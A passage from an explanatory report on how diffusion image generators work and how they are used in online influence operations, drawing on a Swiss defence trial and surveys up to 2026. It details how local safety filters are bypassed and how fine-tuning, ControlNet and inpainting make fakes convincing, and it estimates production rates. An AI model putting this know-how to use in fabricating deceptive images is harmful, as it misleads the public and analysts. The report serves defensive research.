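# Text-to-image diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion and their use in online manipulation

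## How text-to-image diffusion models work and what open release allows

Text-to-image diffusion models turn a written description into a picture. They start with random values and remove noise step by step until an image remains. The best known, Stable Diffusion, came out in August 2022. Anyone with a suitable graphics card could download it and run it at home, without a company monitoring its use. People have worried ever since that such models would fill the internet with fabricated photographs. How far this worry is justified depends largely on whether image quality limits the models' use for manipulation.

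Better image models make online manipulation worse if image quality is what limits it, but they change little if the limit is something else, such as reaching an audience or giving it a reason to believe. In early 2024 there was a good case that quality was the limit. *Synthetic Image Generation in Cyber Influence Operations*, a Swiss trial of open models by Mathys, Willi and colleagues (2024), found that convincing photorealism was still hard to produce. The open models of 2026 are much stronger, so the case needs to be made again.

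A synthetic image is a picture that a generative model has made in whole or in part, such as an invented scene or a real photograph with one altered corner. An influence operation is a coordinated effort to shift an audience's beliefs or behaviour while hiding who is behind it. Mathys and colleagues had workshop participants describe each imagined operation by its actor, objectives, target audience, content, channels and techniques (the technical or psychological weaknesses it exploits). A picture generator helps with the content but does not supply accounts, followers or a grievance to exploit.

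Influence does not always require deception, which means deliberately leading someone to a false belief. A cartoon of a politician as a puppet can sway people who know it is a cartoon. Deception also does not require an image generator, since a real photograph with a false caption can deceive people. Photographic quality matters most when an image has to pass as a record of a real event.

### Adding noise and taking it away

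To a computer an image is a list of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, scaled these numbers to run from −1 to 1 and then buried them in noise over 1,000 small steps. The basic method dates from 2015; theirs was the paper that got high-quality pictures out of it. After t steps, a value that started as x_0 has become

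x_t = √a_t · x_0 + √(1 − a_t) · e

where e is a random draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a_t is the share of the signal left (strictly, of its variance, hence the square roots). That share starts near 1 and falls towards 0.

Suppose a fairly bright value, x_0 = 0.8, gets a noise draw of e = −0.4 when a quarter of the signal is left, so a_t = 0.25. The square roots of a_t and 1 − a_t are 0.5 and about 0.87, so x_t is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.87 × (−0.4), or about 0.05, which is a middling brightness. On Ho and colleagues' schedule, a_t reaches 0.25 a little more than a third of the way through. By the last step it is about 0.00004, and nothing recognisable of the picture remains.

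The training program takes an image, picks a step t at random, draws the noise e and mixes it with the image using the formula, which gives any step without going through the earlier ones. The network receives the mixture and t, and outputs an estimate ê of the noise. Because the program added the noise itself, it has the true noise to compare with the estimate. It adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the average of (e − ê)², and repeats the process over a great many images.

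Probability theory prescribes a weight for each noise level in that average. Ho and colleagues dropped the weights, which in effect moved effort from wiping away faint noise to the harder job of finding a picture under heavy noise. On CIFAR10, a standard set of tiny photographs, their FID fell from 13.51 to 3.17. (FID, the Fréchet inception distance, compares the statistics of generated and real images; lower is better.)

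An estimate of the noise is also an estimate of the picture, because the formula runs backwards:

x_0 ≈ (x_t − √(1 − a_t) · ê) / √a_t

In the example above, a perfect estimate of −0.4 gives back 0.8. An estimate of −0.3 gives about 0.63, so an error of 0.1 in the noise becomes an error of 0.17 in the picture. With only 1 per cent of the signal left, the same error would grow tenfold. Going from noise to image in one step therefore works badly. Many different pictures could lie under heavy noise, so the best single estimate is a blurred average of them.

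The program generates an image in small steps. It fills a canvas with random values, and the network estimates the noise in it. The program subtracts a small part of that estimate, rescales the result, adds fresh noise and repeats the process. The first canvas contains no hidden picture, so the early estimates pick out chance patterns. The next steps strengthen these into a rough layout, and later steps fill in the detail. Ho and colleagues ran the network 1,000 times per image, and later sampling methods cut this to a few dozen. A different random canvas gives a different picture for the same description, so a user who dislikes one result can generate another.

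### Latent diffusion and the home graphics card

Running so many passes through a large network takes a lot of computing at full resolution. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) estimated that training the strongest diffusion models of the time took 150 to 1,000 days of computing on a single data-centre processor. Generating 50,000 sample images took about another five days. Much of this computing went into detail that viewers would not notice.

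To address this, they trained a separate network, an autoencoder, in two halves: an encoder that compresses an image into a small array of numbers (the "latent") and a decoder that turns the array back into an image. Noising and denoising then happen entirely in the small array. In Stable Diffusion, an image of 512 × 512 pixels with three colour values each, or 786,432 numbers, becomes an array of 64 × 64 × 4, or 16,384 numbers, which is 48 times smaller. Each denoising step therefore has fewer numbers to process, and the decoder runs only once, at the end.

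Rombach and colleagues tested how much to compress images by shrinking each side by factors from 1 (no compression) to 32. Training remained slow with very mild compression, while a factor of 32 discarded too much information. After two million training steps, the model with a factor of 8, the factor Stable Diffusion later used, had an FID 38 points better than the model that worked on raw pixels.

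Stability AI, which had provided the computing power, said in its *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* that the model needed under 10 gigabytes of graphics memory and generated an image in a few seconds. Many people who played video games owned a graphics card that met this requirement. The memory and time requirements were low partly because compression greatly reduced the data that the denoising network processed in each pass, and partly because the network was small for its day, at roughly 860 million parameters.

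This compression loses detail. Each cell of the small array represents a block of 8 × 8 pixels, so four numbers replace 192. A face in a crowd that is 24 pixels across is reduced to nine cells, or 36 numbers. That is one reason to expect trouble with small faces and small lettering, and Rombach and colleagues cautioned against relying on the method where pixel-level accuracy matters.

They also warned that cheaper training and generation would make it easier to produce manipulated images and to spread misinformation and spam. That warning would hold even if image quality never improved, because someone who needs a thousand passable images gains more from a low price than from greater realism.

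### Steering the picture with words

Nothing so far ties the picture to a description. Stable Diffusion passes the prompt through CLIP, a text encoder that OpenAI had trained by matching pictures with captions, and gets a list of numbers for each word or part of a word. Layers inside the denoising network then relate those numbers to the half-finished image, by a method called cross-attention. Each location in the image yields a query Q, each word yields a key K and a value V, and the layer computes

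softmax(QKᵀ / √d) · V

where d is the length of a query. The result is a weighted average of the values, in which the words whose keys best match the query count most. The word "red" can thus weigh heavily where a car is taking shape and hardly at all in the sky.

On its own this steering is rather loose. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, found a cheap way to tighten it. During training the developers blank out the text for a random fraction of the examples, so that one network learns to estimate noise both with and without a description. For Stable Diffusion that fraction was 10 per cent, according to CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-3 Model Card* (CompVis is the Munich research group where the model originated). At generation the program obtains both estimates and exaggerates the difference between them:

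ê = e(x_t, no text) + s · [e(x_t, text) − e(x_t, no text)]

With s = 1, the guided estimate equals the ordinary estimate with the text. Suppose the estimate for some value is −0.3 without the text and −0.4 with it. At s = 7.5, the setting in CompVis' example, the guided estimate is −0.3 + 7.5 × (−0.1) = −1.05, well beyond either estimate. This overshoot is deliberate and pushes the result away from images in general and towards images that fit the text.

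Raising the guidance scale s improves image quality but reduces variety. Rombach and colleagues measured both effects on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, using a low s of 1.5. FID improved from 10.56 to 3.60. Precision, roughly the share of generated images that fall within the range of real ones, rose from 0.71 to 0.87, while recall, the share of real variety that the generator covers, fell from 0.62 to 0.48. This trade-off suits a propagandist who wants one convincing picture, but it is less useful to someone who needs several hundred varied ones.

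Stable Diffusion's denoising network was a U-Net, built mostly from convolutional layers, in which each output depends on a small neighbourhood of the image. In 2023 William Peebles and Saining Xie replaced the U-Net with a transformer, the design behind large language models, in which every part of the image can affect every other part at each layer. Stable Diffusion 3 made the same change in 2024. The model still generates images by starting from noise and removing the noise in steps, guided by text.

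### Where the extra fingers came from

The network is trained only to estimate noise accurately. In the process it learns what images look like, but it contains no rule that a hand has five fingers, that parallel rails converge on one vanishing point or that "police" has six letters. It learns such regularities only to the extent that they improve its noise estimates. A viewer notices a sixth finger at once, but the extra finger affects few pixels and so adds little to the average error.

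The early models' errors fit this description. CompVis acknowledged in the model card that Stable Diffusion could not render legible text, did not achieve perfect photorealism, and often failed to render faces and people properly. It also struggled with simple arrangements, such as a red cube on top of a blue sphere.

Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, worked out in detail one mechanism by which these models produce new images. They started from the observation that a network that removed noise perfectly would only reproduce its training images. Every original image therefore comes from imperfect noise removal, and the imperfection must have some structure, or the output would be incoherent.

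The structure they proposed is locality. In a convolutional network, the estimate at each pixel depends only on a window around it, so each patch of the canvas comes to resemble some patch in the training data, regardless of what distant patches come to resemble. The result is a mosaic whose neighbouring patches fit together, though the whole may not make sense. In their simplest example, the training set has two images, one all black and one all white. A perfect network could reproduce only those two images, while a local one generates an enormous number of black-and-white patterns.

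The window also shrinks as generation proceeds. In the networks Kamb and Ganguli examined, it was less than about five pixels across in the late steps. At that stage, whether a strip of cloth becomes a trouser leg depends on its immediate surroundings, not on how many legs the trousers already have, so their networks trained on small pictures of clothing produced trousers with three legs and shirts with three arms. Given the same starting noise, the theory predicted those same images, with a median r² of around 0.9 or better across most of the datasets (1 would be a perfect match).

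Aithal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation*, instead attributed hallucinations to the network smoothing the function it learns. They trained a diffusion model on numbers clustered tightly around 1, 2 and 3. Among 100 million samples, some fell in the gaps between the clusters, where there was no training data. The correct function jumps abruptly from one cluster to the next, but the network learns a smoothed version, so a few samples end up between clusters. Another model, trained on 5,000 photographs of hands, produced hands with extra fingers, which they interpreted as the same effect.

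Both teams worked with small models, so neither result proves what went wrong inside Stable Diffusion, and the two explanations can both be true. Each implies a remedy. Aithal and colleagues found fewer stray samples as the training data grew. They also built a filter that detects stray samples by their unsteadiness in the last denoising steps. On their artificial datasets, it removed over 95 per cent of the bad samples and kept 96 per cent of the good ones. Kamb and Ganguli's local theory fitted less well (a median r² of about 0.77) for a network with attention layers, which connect distant parts of the image, and that network seemed to form coherent objects from the mosaic.

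Developers have since added both data and attention, so errors such as six-fingered hands gave people only temporary protection against deception. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of current models, documents that by October 2026 the leading generators could produce readable lettering in several languages and keep a face consistent across a series of pictures.

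### The release of August 2022

Patrick Esser of Runway and Robin Rombach of the University of Munich led the work on Stable Diffusion. The training data came from LAION, a German non-profit that had collected links to billions of captioned pictures on the web. Later rounds of training used a subset that software had selected for predicted beauty, which may have biased the model towards polished images and away from the dull, badly lit snapshots that make up much real photographic evidence. Training took 150,000 processor-hours, at a reported cost of about $600,000. Few covert operators would spend that much on their own model, and Mathys and colleagues assumed that even technically skilled ones would rely on what others had released.

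Stability AI first gave the model to about a thousand researchers and then, on 22 August, to everyone. Open Future's *Stable Diffusion text to image generator released under an open license* (2022) records that the release included the code and the trained parameters. OpenAI's DALL-E 2 could already do something similar, but only through OpenAI's own service. Willison (2022) wrote in *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal* that the crucial difference with Stable Diffusion was that "they released the whole thing".

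Stable Diffusion came with two safeguards. One was its licence, CreativeML OpenRAIL-M, which permitted commercial use, had to accompany every copy, and prohibited certain uses, including generating false information. Reputable companies have a reason to follow such a licence, but it does little to deter people whose work depends on hiding their identity, and the developer receives no record of what they make on a private computer.

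The other safeguard was software that screened finished images. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* described it as included by default, with settings that users could readily adjust. It ran on the user's own machine, so the people it was meant to restrain controlled it. According to the model card in Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1-5*, the filter compared each output with a fixed list of concepts for sexual content, so even when switched on it would have passed a fabricated photograph of a minister under arrest. DALL-E 2, by contrast, had filters against images of public figures, as ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022) noted a few days before Stable Diffusion's public release.

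Even the sexual-content filter did not hold people back for long. Within two days of the release, Reddit had closed three forums devoted to pornographic images made with the model. Meyer (2022), in *Stable Diffusion's push to develop A.I. 'art' technology is like a sprint*, reported for *Fortune* that version 2, released that November, had more trouble producing celebrities and nudity, partly because Stability AI had cleaned the training data. Removing material from the training data is a sturdier measure than a filter because users cannot switch the missing knowledge back on. But people still had version 1 on their hard drives. Common Sense Media's *Stable Diffusion* notes that, after a later update too, anyone could remove the new protections or keep using an older version.

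### Open-weight and hosted models

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, people can download and run on their own hardware, whatever the licence. Many writers call these models "open source", although some of their licences forbid commercial use. A hosted model stays on its provider's computers, and people use it through a website or a programming interface.

Whether a model is hosted or open-weight determines who can intervene, and when. The provider of a hosted model can refuse a prompt, inspect the result before handing it over, add a watermark, keep records and close an account. With an open-weight model, all of these are up to the user. According to Wu and colleagues, the remaining constraints are the licence, the cost of hardware and the law on what people may distribute. A developer also cannot recall an open release after discovering a problem.

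Hosted models can be misused too, because the company running one can refuse harmful requests but may not do so. In 2026, Canada's privacy commissioner found that people had used Grok, a hosted chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to make sexualised pictures of others without their consent.

Even a strict provider cannot catch every deceptive use. A request for a flooded street at night with a rescue boat looks innocent, and illustrators often make such requests. The deception begins when someone posts the picture with the name of a real town and yesterday's date, and by then the provider is no longer involved. Prompt filters work best when the request itself contains the offending content, such as a named politician or a nude. For generic scenes of disaster, war or hardship, an operator may have little need for an open model, except to save money, avoid watermarks or avoid creating an account.

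### Fine-tuning, ControlNet and inpainting

Open weights also let users alter the model. Three additions matter for manipulation because each supplies something a text prompt alone does not.

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a small set of images, for example of one person or object. A general model's training data may include thousands of pictures of a head of state and perhaps none of a provincial mayor. DreamBooth, a fine-tuning method from 2022, links a new subject to a unique text label, which the user can then include in any prompt. Mathys and colleagues note that three to five photographs are often enough. Most public figures and many private individuals have that many online.

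Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, adapts a model without the large amount of memory needed to retrain the whole network. It leaves each large table of parameters W unchanged and learns a correction that is the product of two thin tables, B and A, so that the model uses W + BA. If W has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it holds a million numbers, while a B of 1,000 × 8 and an A of 8 × 1,000 together hold only 16,000. The resulting files are small enough to share easily, and hobbyists swap thousands of them on websites. When one person teaches a model a particular face, uniform or vehicle, everyone who downloads the file can use the result.

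ControlNet adds a second input alongside the text, such as a sketch or a map of the edges in a photograph, and the output follows its lines. It trains a copy of part of the network on the new input while the original stays frozen. The second input supplies the geometry that the generator lacks. Edges from a real photograph already have the correct perspective and, if it shows a vehicle, the right number of wheels, so the generator only has to fill in surfaces. Mathys and colleagues observe that this also reduces unwanted artifacts.

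In inpainting, the user marks an area of an image, and the model fills it with new content that matches the surroundings, leaving the rest unchanged. This can repair a bad hand in a synthetic picture or add a new object to a genuine photograph. The second use is probably more troubling, because much of the image's quality comes from the camera, and details such as the street, the weather and the shop signs are real and will match other pictures of the place.

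The fills were imperfect at first. When Rombach and colleagues showed people an untouched photograph next to a version that their model had partly filled in, the viewers preferred the filled version 21 per cent of the time, compared with the roughly 50 per cent expected if the two had been indistinguishable. However, those viewers could compare the altered copy with the original, which somebody scrolling through a news feed can't do.

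## Trial production of influence material with open models

Developers choose the examples in their announcements, so these are a poor guide to what an outsider could get from an open model in ordinary use. In a trial published in March 2024, Mathys and colleagues played the part of people planning influence operations and tried to make the pictures those people would want. Three of them worked at a Swiss university of applied sciences, and the fourth, Raphael Meier, worked at the Cyber-Defence Campus, a research centre of the Swiss defence procurement office armasuisse. They used Stable Diffusion 1.5, from 2022, and the larger Stable Diffusion XL, from 2023, together with fine-tuning, ControlNet and inpainting.

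### Seven imagined operations

The work began with a workshop for specialists in machine learning and cybersecurity. The organisers compared five existing schemes for describing influence operations and reduced them to the six headings already mentioned, from actor to technique. The participants proposed seven scenarios, and the team then made images for five of them.

| Scenario | Objective | Target | Pictures made |
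|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic force multiplier | Deter an enemy and tie up its resources | Enemy forces and their allies | Rocket launchers |
| Intelligence DDoS | Overload an enemy's intelligence service | That service | None |
| Tailored military disinformation | Mislead analysts and troops | A vulnerable enemy unit and the intelligence service | Tanks and soldiers in real photographs of Kharkiv |
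| Environmentalists | Damage the reputation of heavy carbon emitters | The public and journalists | Environmental activists behaving hypocritically |
| Sinaloa Cartel | Improve the cartel's image and recruit members | Members, local communities, the public | Charity handouts and luxury goods |
| Prevent CO2 regulation | Block new rules at a climate conference | Delegations from developing countries | None |
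| Undermine democracy | Gain influence and weaken the state | Citizens of a Western democracy | Cartoons, memes and invented photographs of public figures |

("DDoS" is short for distributed denial of service, an attack that floods a website with requests until it stops responding.)

Influence operations use images for very different purposes, which affects how closely people examine them. An intelligence analyst may enlarge a photograph of a rocket launcher to count its wheels, but people don't check whether a cartoon character has the right number of fingers.

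In one scenario, workshop participants had imagined extreme environmentalists fabricating research or slandering the executives of polluting companies. Mathys and colleagues found fake research too specialised to attempt. They also doubted that many companies had an executive famous enough for a picture to hurt the firm, a problem that better image quality would not have solved. They made the activists the victims instead, with pictures of a well-known one eating meat and travelling by private jet.

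### Cartoons, strong emotion and shock

The team had most success with images that were obviously not photographs. Stable Diffusion XL produced pictures of Greta Thunberg, Bill Gates and Olaf Scholz, then Germany's chancellor, in a range of artistic styles. It needed no extra training for this and was much faster than a human illustrator. The team also made memes from two menacing cartoons of Gates with pop culture references, adding the captions by hand.

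The model also easily produced strong facial expressions. Its images of Elvis Presley and Marilyn Monroe had expressions far too exaggerated to look natural, which would make them unconvincing as news photographs but suitable for jokes or smears.

Other pictures were meant to shock. One showed two frightened young children in a laboratory cage, to accompany an invented story about a public figure testing vaccines on children. Mathys and colleagues argued that such a picture can arouse pity or disgust at first glance, even in someone who then realises that it is synthetic. This is plausible, and if so, visible flaws matter less, but they did not measure viewers' reactions.

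### Rocket launchers, tanks and hands

Photographs were much harder to produce. In the force-multiplier scenario, an army wants to keep its enemy unsure how many HIMARS launchers (American truck-mounted rocket systems) it has and where they are. The team had no launcher to photograph, so it fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on pictures from the internet. Images generated from text prompts alone often had too many axles, a malformed missile pod or a second antenna above the cab. Adding edge maps from real photographs through ControlNet made the geometry much more reliable. The team chose each of the two pictures it presented as its best from 16 generated versions. Both looked real at first glance, but the tyres were irregular close up.

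Fine-tuning also led several pictures of a launcher in a dark garage to repeat the flag, wall structure and orange colour of what seemed to be one particular training photograph. This should worry an operator, because an analyst who found that photograph online would have good reason to reject the copies. An army with its own launchers could avoid this by training on unpublished photographs.

In the Kharkiv scenario, an intelligence service wants its enemy to waste ammunition on nonexistent tanks, and perhaps to hit civilian buildings. The team inpainted tanks and soldiers into real photographs of the city, so the landmarks were authentic. In two of the pictures, it also made the facades look damaged. Inpainting tended to change the street around the new object as well. Pasting only the object into the original photograph solved this, but the object then had no shadow and its lighting usually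 did not match the scene. Stable Diffusion XL gave no satisfactory results for inpainting, so all the inpainted pictures in the study were made with the older version 1.5.

The generated people had the defects early models were known for. Hands lacked thumbs, had fingers that bent where there was no joint, or looked like several hands grown together. Some faces had more than one row of teeth. Errors were more persistent in people farther from the camera, as expected from a model that compresses each small face into a few dozen numbers. Windows and railings had wavy lines, and lettering was unreadable.

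Prompts for two famous people in one picture caused a separate problem. When the team asked for Kim Jong Un and Vladimir Putin having dinner together, Putin was sometimes missing and sometimes wearing Kim's clothes. Other pictures contained the same person twice. Cross-attention lets every part of the image draw on every word of the prompt, but it does not assign each name to a separate body. Rewording and reweighting the prompts did not fix this, or reduce the activist's enormous helping of chicken wings to a believable size. The merging is the more serious failure for an operator, since a compromising photograph often needs two recognisable people.

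Fine-tuning on faces achieved little. The team collected 71 photographs of Gates, 52 of Scholz and 10 of Thunberg. The model already produced good likenesses of Gates and Thunberg, and training did not noticeably improve them. Scholz's likeness was weaker and remained so after training. These results are limited evidence about fine-tuning in general, because all three people are famous enough to have been in the original training data and the team could explore only some of the many training options. The trial also did not test the method's obvious use, which is to generate images of somebody who is not in the training data.

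The team got its most realistic people from a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 that hobbyists had fine-tuned and shared. Its images were more photorealistic than those from the newer Stable Diffusion XL, although the faces often looked too perfect, as if retouched. The team was surprised to find that the site where hobbyists exchange such files already had a model for the rocket-launcher scenario. A real operator can build on all of the hobbyists' work, so a short trial by a small team probably understates what was possible even in 2024.

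### Half an hour per picture

One image could take up to half an hour, including denoising and retouching. At that rate, one person would make 16 images in an eight-hour day, or 80 in a working week. Simple cartoons would be faster, but choosing the best set of images for a scenario took additional time.

Sixteen images a day is enough for some operations. Someone who wants one false photograph of a minister in a nightclub can spend a whole day on it and discard 15 attempts. That rate is too slow for overloading an intelligence service, since one operator would need 625 working days to make 10,000 images. If the operator skipped retouching and selection, only the graphics card would limit output. At ten seconds per image, it would produce 8,640 in 24 hours, many of them with obvious flaws.

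Equipment was a smaller obstacle. The lightest setups in the trial needed a graphics card with 8 gigabytes of memory, and most ran on cards with 24. Mathys and colleagues judged such equipment affordable for an average citizen of a moderately affluent country. The software was free but often broke, and fixing it took some programming knowledge.

Mathys and colleagues concluded that it was not yet possible to make synthetic images that withstand scrutiny. They expected such images to matter sooner in propaganda and conspiracy stories, which need not look real, and in masses of low-quality pictures that distract people or make them doubt what they see online. Bad pictures may distract or create doubt nearly as well as good ones, since even an obvious fake reminds people that pictures can be fake. They also warned defence units not to neglect older techniques such as recontextualised images,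 which are real photographs presented with a false caption, date or place.

The study provides good evidence about production but very little about effect, because no audience saw the pictures during the study. The team judged its own pictures, as experts who knew where to look for flaws. That standard is right for a picture of a rocket launcher meant to fool military analysts, but probably far too strict for one of an activist on a private jet, which most people would see for a second or two on a phone.

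The operators were also few (the paper has four authors), and their expertise was in machine learning and cyber defence. A practised photo retoucher might have got better results from the same models. Apart from the 16 versions of each launcher picture, the paper gives no count of failures, so readers cannot calculate a success rate. No second team attempted the same pictures with ordinary editing software or old photographs, so the trial does not show whether the generator saved any effort.

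### Mass, tempo and surprise

Meier (2025), in *Threats and Opportunities in AI-generated Images for Armed Forces*, considered how armies could use AI-generated images if producing them became more automated. Meier applied several principles from B. A. Friedman's book *On Tactics* to information instead of troops.

Mass means producing more images than the other side can sort. An army could flood the social media channels that enemy analysts search for clues. It could also hide a damaging picture, such as a leaked photograph that reveals the location of an air-defence system, among many similar ones. The images do not have to withstand close study, as long as analysts have to spend time on them.

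Tempo means acting faster than an opponent can. Generating a picture takes less time than sending a photographer, and false pictures slow the opponent's decisions because somebody has to check them.

Surprise means confronting the opponent with material it has no procedure for handling. In Meier's hypothetical example, an attacker slips synthetic satellite images into the commercial imagery that an army buys. The army's commanders then underestimate the enemy's strength in some area and lose a battle there. Breaking into that supply chain would surely be harder than making the images.

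Producing material in volume and at speed depends on automation, and Meier thought the main obstacle was that a human still had to judge whether each picture looked real and suited its purpose. Stable Diffusion could generate an image in seconds, and software could confirm that it contained, say, a person. Meier thought large language models were the most promising way to automate the remaining judgement. He also expected the problem of people merging into one another to disappear as developers found better ways to control what goes where in an image. Convincing photographs of anything beyond portraits were still hard to make.

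Meier also described an advantage of generated images that does not depend on their quality. A fact-checker may trace a reused photograph to its original through reverse image search, but a newly generated picture has no original to find. This may be the best reason for a covert operator to choose a mediocre synthetic image over a much better stolen photograph.

Meier found that synthetic images had mostly strengthened existing threats. The one exception was criminals' use of them to find victims. They post the images on social media, see which users react, and then approach those users with romance scams or phishing messages. Flaws in the images may help the criminals by filtering out sceptics.

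Meier analyses tactics and reports no new production trial. In January 2026, *Real or fake?* (Thäler, 2026), an article from armasuisse, still described photorealistic results as extremely difficult to achieve. But the article presented the Cyber-Defence Campus's earlier studies, illustrated with the same two rocket-launcher pictures, and described no test of a newer model. It is therefore weak evidence about what open models can do in 2026.

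### The open models of 2026

By autumn 2026, an operator could choose among much stronger models. In September, Alibaba's Qwen team released Qwen-Image-2.1, whose image-generating part has 7 billion parameters, about eight times as many as the original Stable Diffusion network. Wu and colleagues' survey also lists Ideogram 4.0 and Tencent's HunyuanImage-3.0 among the open-weight models. Black Forest Labs, which several of Stable Diffusion's developers founded, has released the weights of some of its FLUX models since 2024, and a Russian influence campaign has used FLUX. The survey lists the company's newest model, FLUX 3, as a commercial release.

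The evidence on these models differs from that of the Swiss trial. Wu and colleagues surveyed public documentation up to 1 October 2026, and for the open-weight models this consists almost entirely of the developers' own statements. The survey covers a fair amount about Qwen-Image-2.1 but little about HunyuanImage-3.0 beyond the fact that its weights are open.

If Alibaba says that its model takes ten reference images, anyone who downloads it can check. Claims about quality need more care. Martindale (2026), in *Alibaba claims new Qwen Image 2.1 AI model beats Google Nano Banana*, reported that Qwen-Image-2.1 beat Google's hosted Nano Banana 2.0, but on Alibaba's internal benchmarks. A high score on those benchmarks may not mean that the model can produce a convincing photograph of a particular street with a tank in it. Nobody seems to have repeated the Swiss exercise with the new models,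 though doing so would be inexpensive and useful.

Alibaba has tightened the licence for its Qwen-Image models. It released the first Qwen-Image in August 2025 under Apache 2.0, which allows commercial use, modification and redistribution. The French developers' site Developpez.com noted in *Alibaba Cloud lance Qwen-Image-2.1, un modèle IA de génération d'images* that the new version no longer uses Apache 2.0. Qwen-Image-2.1 has a research licence, and commercial users need a separate one, according to gen-ai.news' September 2026 report on the release. The code that runs Ideogram 4.0 is under Apache 2.0, but the model's weights are for non-commercial use only.

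Like Stable Diffusion's licence, these terms do little to stop a covert operator. They might deter an influence-for-hire firm that has a registered office and something to lose, but such a firm could keep using the 2025 model under the old licence.

### Lettering, faces and edits

Lettering was a clear failure in the Swiss trial, and developers have since worked hard to improve it. Qwen (2025) advertised the first Qwen-Image as exceptionally good at rendering text, especially Chinese. But in a reporter's test described in VentureBeat's *Qwen Image is a powerful open source new AI image generator*, the model misspelt text and failed to follow prompts correctly, even after repeated attempts and rewording. The test was short and informal, and Alibaba has since replaced the model, so the result is weak evidence about Qwen-Image-2.1, though it is a reason to treat developers' advertising with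 caution.

The evidence for hosted models is firmer. In tests in April 2026, two Chinese news outlets used GPT Image 2, OpenAI's hosted generator, to replace portraits, names and dates on pictures of identity documents. Wu and colleagues, who describe these tests, caution that accuracy still varies with script, type size and layout.

The open models can probably now render the text on a banner or a shop sign, but they are less dependable for a page of small print. The Swiss team could make a false photograph but had to add a meme's caption by hand. An operator with a generator that spells correctly can also try to fake a company notice, an invoice or a screenshot of a message. Such pictures have no hands or shadows to get wrong, and people tend to pay more attention to their text than to their appearance.

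Keeping a person or object consistent across images used to require fine-tuning. Now a user can supply reference pictures along with the prompt. According to TechNode's *Alibaba’s Qwen open-sources Qwen-Image-2.1 for unified image generation and editing* (2026), Qwen-Image-2.1 can combine up to ten. Among hosted models, Alibaba's Qwen-Image 3.0 Pro accepts at most three, while Google's Nano Banana Pro accepts fourteen and, according to Google, can keep five characters consistent.

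The number of reference images a model accepts does not measure how closely its output resembles a person. The Swiss trial left open whether a model could reproduce the likeness of a private person or minor official with only a handful of photographs online, and the developers' descriptions do not settle this. The developers also do not report how often two people still merge. Meier's forecast that merging would fade was probably right, since a model that can combine ten references must have some way to keep them apart, but a count of failures would be better evidence than a list of features.

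Wu and colleagues point out that, to anyone checking a story, several pictures of the same person at the same event look like independent confirmation from several photographers. The pictures confirm nothing if one operator made them all from the same references.

Local editing has also changed since the Swiss team had to go back to a 2022 model to insert its tanks. Qwen-Image-2.1 combines generation and editing in a single model and lets users change a marked region of a photograph, the task that went badly in the Kharkiv picture. It can also generate objects on a transparent background to lay over another picture, though a tank added that way would still need a shadow. The model would have to be tested to see whether it gets the shadow right when it edits the photograph directly.

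Repeated editing may matter more than any single edit. An operator can have the model repair flaws one at a time, changing only the affected part of the picture. OpenAI's hosted models also allow this, but a filter may block any step. On a private computer nothing blocks the edits, so the operator can continue until the picture is good enough or the repairs start to damage other parts of it.

Higher resolution should improve small faces. TechNode reports that Qwen-Image-2.1 produces 2K images, roughly 2,000 pixels across, compared with 512 for Stable Diffusion 1.5. A distant face 24 pixels wide in the old format would be about 96 pixels wide in the new one, which leaves more room for detail in the eyes and teeth. Perception experiments would be needed to show how real viewers judge the results. There is less evidence on how well the model draws the wheels of a rocket launcher. The sample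 pictures that Qwen published with the faster Turbo version include portraits, people in motion and posters, but a military analyst would need to see details such as axles.

### Time and cost

The hardware needed has hardly changed since 2024. Qwen-Image-2.1 runs on an Nvidia RTX 3090, a 2020 card with 24 gigabytes of memory, the same amount that the Swiss team mostly used. At two bytes each, its 7 billion parameters take up 14 gigabytes, which leaves some room for the text encoder and the image in progress. An operator who already owns such a card pays only for electricity and upkeep, so cost remains a minor limit, as it was in 2024, at least for a model of this size.

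Generation time has fallen considerably. Martindale gives less than 30 seconds per image on the same card. At that speed, the 16 candidates that the Swiss team generated for each launcher picture would take at most eight minutes, and the card could produce 60 such batches in an eight-hour day. In October Alibaba released the Turbo version, which needs 8 denoising steps instead of 40, according to gen-ai.news' *Alibaba Qwen Releases Qwen-Image-2.1-Turbo, an 8-Step 7B Image Model* (2026). If the time fell in proportion, a batch of 16 would take about a minute and a half, and the card could produce 300 batches, or 4,800 pictures, in the same day.

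An operator who wanted to keep up would have a minute and a half to choose the best image from each batch and check it for errors. The half hour that Mathys and colleagues reported has therefore probably shrunk to a few minutes, spent mostly on looking and choosing. Language models that accept images are now widely available and could do part of this work, such as discarding pictures with a misspelt sign or a missing landmark. Choosing the picture that will move a particular audience is harder to automate, because the program would need information about what moves that audience, which the operator may not have.

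## Experiments on whether people can tell synthetic images from photographs

The Swiss team judged its own images, as developers mostly do, so experiments with ordinary viewers give a better idea of whether an image can pass as a photograph. Participants usually see synthetic images and photographs one at a time and say which are which. Average accuracy in the main experiments ranges from 54 to 85 per cent, where guessing would give 50, and it does not fall steadily as the generators improve.

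The two largest experiments used images from 2024 and are now mostly of historical interest. *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?* (Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues, 2025) analysed a week of play in an online quiz from Microsoft. The quiz's roughly 700 synthetic images came from DALL-E 3, Midjourney v6, Amazon's Titan and two versions of Stable Diffusion, along with some faces from older generators. For *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025), Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues made over 3,000 images of people with Midjourney, Adobe's Firefly and Stable Diffusion (1.5 and XL), and kept 450 that did not look synthetic at first glance.

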